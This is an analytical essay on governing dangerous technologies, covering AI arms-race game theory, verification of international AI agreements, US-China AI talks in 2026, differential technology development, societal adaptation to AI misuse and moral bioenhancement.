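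The preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) takes the opposite view, that states and companies are in the first game. A developer that accelerates gets a decisive lead if competitors hold back, and has to accelerate to survive if they don't. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and finds AI the hardest to control on every one. For example, Dasdan argues that AI has great economic as well as military value, that nobody can separate its civilian and military uses, and that leading in it brings prestige rather than disgrace. To show how fast such competition can escalate, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where the two sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

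Economic value is the strongest of these points. A government that gave up advanced AI might lose a large part of its future income as well as a weapon, unlike one that gave up nerve gas. The point about verification is weaker. Dasdan considers biological weapons easier to verify than AI because they need observable facilities, but the Soviet Union hid dozens of such facilities behind a civilian medical company, and the data centre needed to train a leading AI model is much harder to hide. The drone war also involved two armies that were already fighting, so it is weak evidence about states at peace.

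Dasdan also argues that a race would probably make even the winner worse off, because the winner would deploy an unsafe system. A state that believed this would not race against a rival it trusted to hold back. The two claims are consistent only if states ignore the danger or expect their rivals to race anyway, and Dasdan accepts that the argument from catastrophe weakens if states discount the risk. Dasdan and Abiri therefore disagree partly about what leaders believe, and evidence and diplomacy can change those beliefs.

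### What an agreement on AI would need

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it, because people there can use foreign AI systems and be harmed by AI accidents abroad. They suggest an international organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It might also control the inputs of AI, such as chips. According to Dasdan, worldwide labour standards would require verification, penalties and enough members, and an agreement on AI would need the same.

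Verification and penalties can turn the first game into the second. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a state that deregulates, and the penalty is 4, the expected penalty is 2. This has the same effect on the state's decision as a harm of 2 from its own technology, provided that the other members punish every state that is caught.

Inspectors could start with advanced chips and large data centres, the choke points of AI development. But counting chips doesn't show what they are being used to train, and a government would hesitate to let foreigners read the code of its military systems. As training costs fall, inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think the great powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

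Members could penalize a state that cheated by refusing to sell it chips. This would do little to deter China while the United States already restricts those sales, because China would face the penalty whether or not it cheated. The United States would have to offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance, and then be ready to restore them if China cheated.

The agreement would also need the right members. If one deregulating state is enough to start a race, every rival must comply. If each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all do is 59% for five rivals and 35% for ten. However, a small country without data centres matters little. The essential members are the United States, China, and the countries that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could persuade others to join, much as the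 ozone treaty offered poorer members money.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no limits on its development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two leaders left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

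Trump and Xi took different public positions. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the meeting Trump said of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* describes the American government as focused on keeping its lead and the Chinese government as publicly emphasising oversight. But a country that is behind benefits if the leader slows down, so Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself.

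In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped the US and China would exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said this meant that neither side would launch a major military operation without a person taking part. The rule is sensible, but neither side can easily check that the other follows it, because an outsider cannot tell whether the officer who approved a strike considered it carefully or just pressed a button.

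In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

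Whether dialogue helps depends on which game the two states are in. In the first game, it changes nothing, because each side does better by deregulating anyway. In the second, it can decide the outcome, because reports of accidents give each government a better idea of *h*, and a record of honest reporting gives each more reason to trust the other. Since nobody knows which game it is and talks require few resources, both governments have good reason to continue them.

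### Developing the safer technology first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed that societies try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. This approach, now usually called differential technology development, aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, so it can work even if Bostrom is right that people will eventually develop nearly everything that is possible.

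Suppose a technique for making dangerous microbes will arrive ten years before a good defence, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is about 18%. If governments delay the technique by three years and better funding brings the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks to three years and the chance falls to about 6%, without a permanent ban on the technique.

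In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk in this way. The biological example in the table is gene therapy, in which doctors often use an altered virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Research that helps these viruses enter cells more easily or avoid the immune system could also help someone design a worse disease. The AI example is an agent that searches software for flaws.

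| Kind | What it does | Gene therapy with altered viruses | AI agents that find software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | Viruses that cannot multiply in the patient | Controls that keep the agent inside its test environment |
| Defensive technology | Protects people against the risky technology | Air filters, and drugs that work against many viruses | Tools that repair flaws before attackers can use them |
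| Substitute technology | Provides a similar benefit with less risk | Tiny fat particles that carry the gene without a virus | Narrow checking programs that cannot act on other computers |

Companies may adopt safety technology to avoid accidents, but attackers will leave it out. Defensive technology matters more against deliberate misuse because it protects people from users who ignore the rules. A good substitute reduces demand for the dangerous technology, as the replacements for CFCs did. It has to be nearly as useful as the original, which is a serious obstacle for AGI because a collection of narrow tools may never be as useful as one system that can do everything.

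Markets tend to underfund defences, since a company that develops a better way to detect epidemics cannot charge everyone it protects. Governments therefore have to pay for much of the work or promise to buy the results. This spending imposes no binding rules on companies, so they have less reason to resist it or move abroad. A state can also fund defences without waiting for its rivals, and the results may protect those rivals too.

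The main difficulty is that people often cannot tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. Scientists have made flu viruses more contagious to learn which natural strains to watch, but their results might also help someone start an epidemic. A tool that finds software flaws protects a company that runs it before attackers do, but harms the company if attackers run it first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who could vaccinate his own side before releasing the disease.

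Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. The method then helped turn language models into popular products, which increased the pressure to build stronger ones. Substitutes can cause new harm too, as CFCs did when they replaced poisonous refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer.

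Some defences are much less likely than others to help an attacker. An attacker could learn almost nothing from the design of an air filter, and a secure backup of a hospital's records is equally hard to turn into a weapon. A government unsure which research to fund could start with defences like these and examine more carefully any project that must create a danger in order to study it. This rule would delay some useful vaccines, because developing them can require work with dangerous viruses.

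### Adapting once many people have the capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* addresses what can be done when control over access to AI begins to fail. It divides efforts to reduce the risks of AI into two groups. The first changes which capabilities developers create and who gets them, for example through licences or safety training. The second, adaptation, takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the resulting harm.

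One argument for adaptation is the access effect. As more developers can afford a given capability, controls on it weaken. By 2024, a total of 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. Restrictions also affect harmless users. If a model refuses all questions about viruses to avoid helping terrorists, it can't help medical students with theirs.

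Adaptation can act at three points. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* illustrates them with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets:

1. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the police can make punishment more likely.
2. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to recognise such emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
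3. Remedy reduces the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the thief's customer doesn't know which to believe.

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply, because the expected loss is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average damage. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence cuts the success rate to 2% and remedy halves the damage, the loss falls to $10 million, even though none of the three measures is very effective by itself. But if cheaper AI increased the number of attempts tenfold, the loss would return to $100 million, so a society has to keep adapting as long as the number of capable attackers keeps growing.

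The same approach works for larger dangers. A state can counter AI-made election propaganda by making interference a crime, helping voters check where a video came from and, in an extreme case, rerunning the election. It can prepare for an attack on the power grid by sharing warnings between companies, building spare capacity and planning quick repairs.

Many adaptation measures are state regulation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites the historical example of road safety in Britain, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits. Adaptation shifts state regulation from the few companies that make the technology to the many places where it could do harm. Those places are easier to find than an anonymous attacker, and a power company, for example, cannot move to another country to avoid the rules.

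Potential victims have to pay for much of their own protection. A village clinic may not be able to afford the security that a large bank can. The developer whose model made the attacks possible pays nothing unless the law requires it. A government could correct this by taxing developers and using the money to protect weaker organisations.

Time is a more serious limit on adaptation, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. Adaptation is also least useful when the first harm is a catastrophe. A country can rerun an election or repair a power line, but it cannot reverse the deaths from an epidemic, so it has to prevent the release or stop the disease early. Protection against engineered microbes therefore has to rely more on controlling the capability itself.

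### Changing human motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that even good institutions will fail unless people themselves become morally better. They set out the argument most fully in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). It goes roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people in a few minutes, but few people ever have an opportunity to save several lives at once. A living body needs many things to go right, and an attacker has to disrupt only one of them.
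2. Technology increases the power to harm, and it will eventually let small groups or individuals kill millions.
3. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and their concern hardly grows with the number of victims.
4. Liberal states cannot solve the problem alone. They cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every attacker without ceasing to be liberal, and their voters reject sacrifices for the sake of foreigners or future generations.
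5. Moral education has improved people's behaviour far more slowly than science has increased their power.
6. Scientists should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, in addition to education.

Persson and Savulescu call the last step moral bioenhancement. It could involve drugs or, eventually, genetic changes. They don't claim that an effective treatment exists, and they would use one alongside laws and education. In a 2008 article they argued that there would be strong reasons to make a safe, effective treatment compulsory if it became available, because the people who need it most are the least likely to want it.

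The first two steps are plausible and close to Bostrom's account of easy weapons. The fourth assumes that a state must either watch everyone or fail, which underestimates narrower measures such as DNA screening, where only one kind of purchase is monitored. The fifth is open to dispute because many countries have abolished slavery and extended the vote to women without biologically altering people's brains, and these changes took far less time than any known biological change in human nature.

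There is also little evidence that the sixth step is feasible. Early experiments suggested that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, made people more trusting, but later studies did not reliably reproduce the effect. Other experiments found that oxytocin made people favour their own group. A drug that increased loyalty could make terrorism worse, since many terrorists are already very loyal to their comrades.

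The philosopher John Harris objects that this kind of moral enhancement threatens freedom. If a treatment makes people unable to choose wrongly, they deserve no credit for choosing well. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are kind by nature are no less free than others, and that a treatment could make more people like them. Their reply is a good one for a treatment that strengthens sympathy and leaves the decision to the person. It does not justify forcing the treatment on an adult who has done nothing wrong.

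The remedy also relies on the kind of technology it is meant to make safe. Drugs and genetic changes that reliably altered people's motives would give great power to whoever controlled them. A government could use them to make its citizens obedient and claim that it had made them more moral. The scientists, companies and officials in charge would also have the same moral defects as everyone else, at least at first. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge this problem but think leaving human nature unchanged is more dangerous.

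The plan would fail to protect against mass murder if even a few people refused treatment. Bostrom's estimate implies that about 8,000 people would destroy civilisation given the chance. A perfect treatment that reached 99% of humanity would still leave 80 of them, even if they were no more likely than others to refuse. To bring the expected number below one, it would have to reach more than 99.98% of people. That would require a worldwide authority able to find and treat everyone, with much of the state power that liberals object to in mass surveillance. Genetic changes to embryos would also take decades to have much effect, because they would not alter anyone already born.

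Moral enhancement is more promising for problems that can be solved without changing the worst few people. If a treatment or a better school curriculum made most voters slightly more willing to make sacrifices for others, a government could pass a carbon tax or fund defences against epidemics even if some stayed as selfish as before. A state could pursue this through education without waiting for a drug or forcing anyone to take one.
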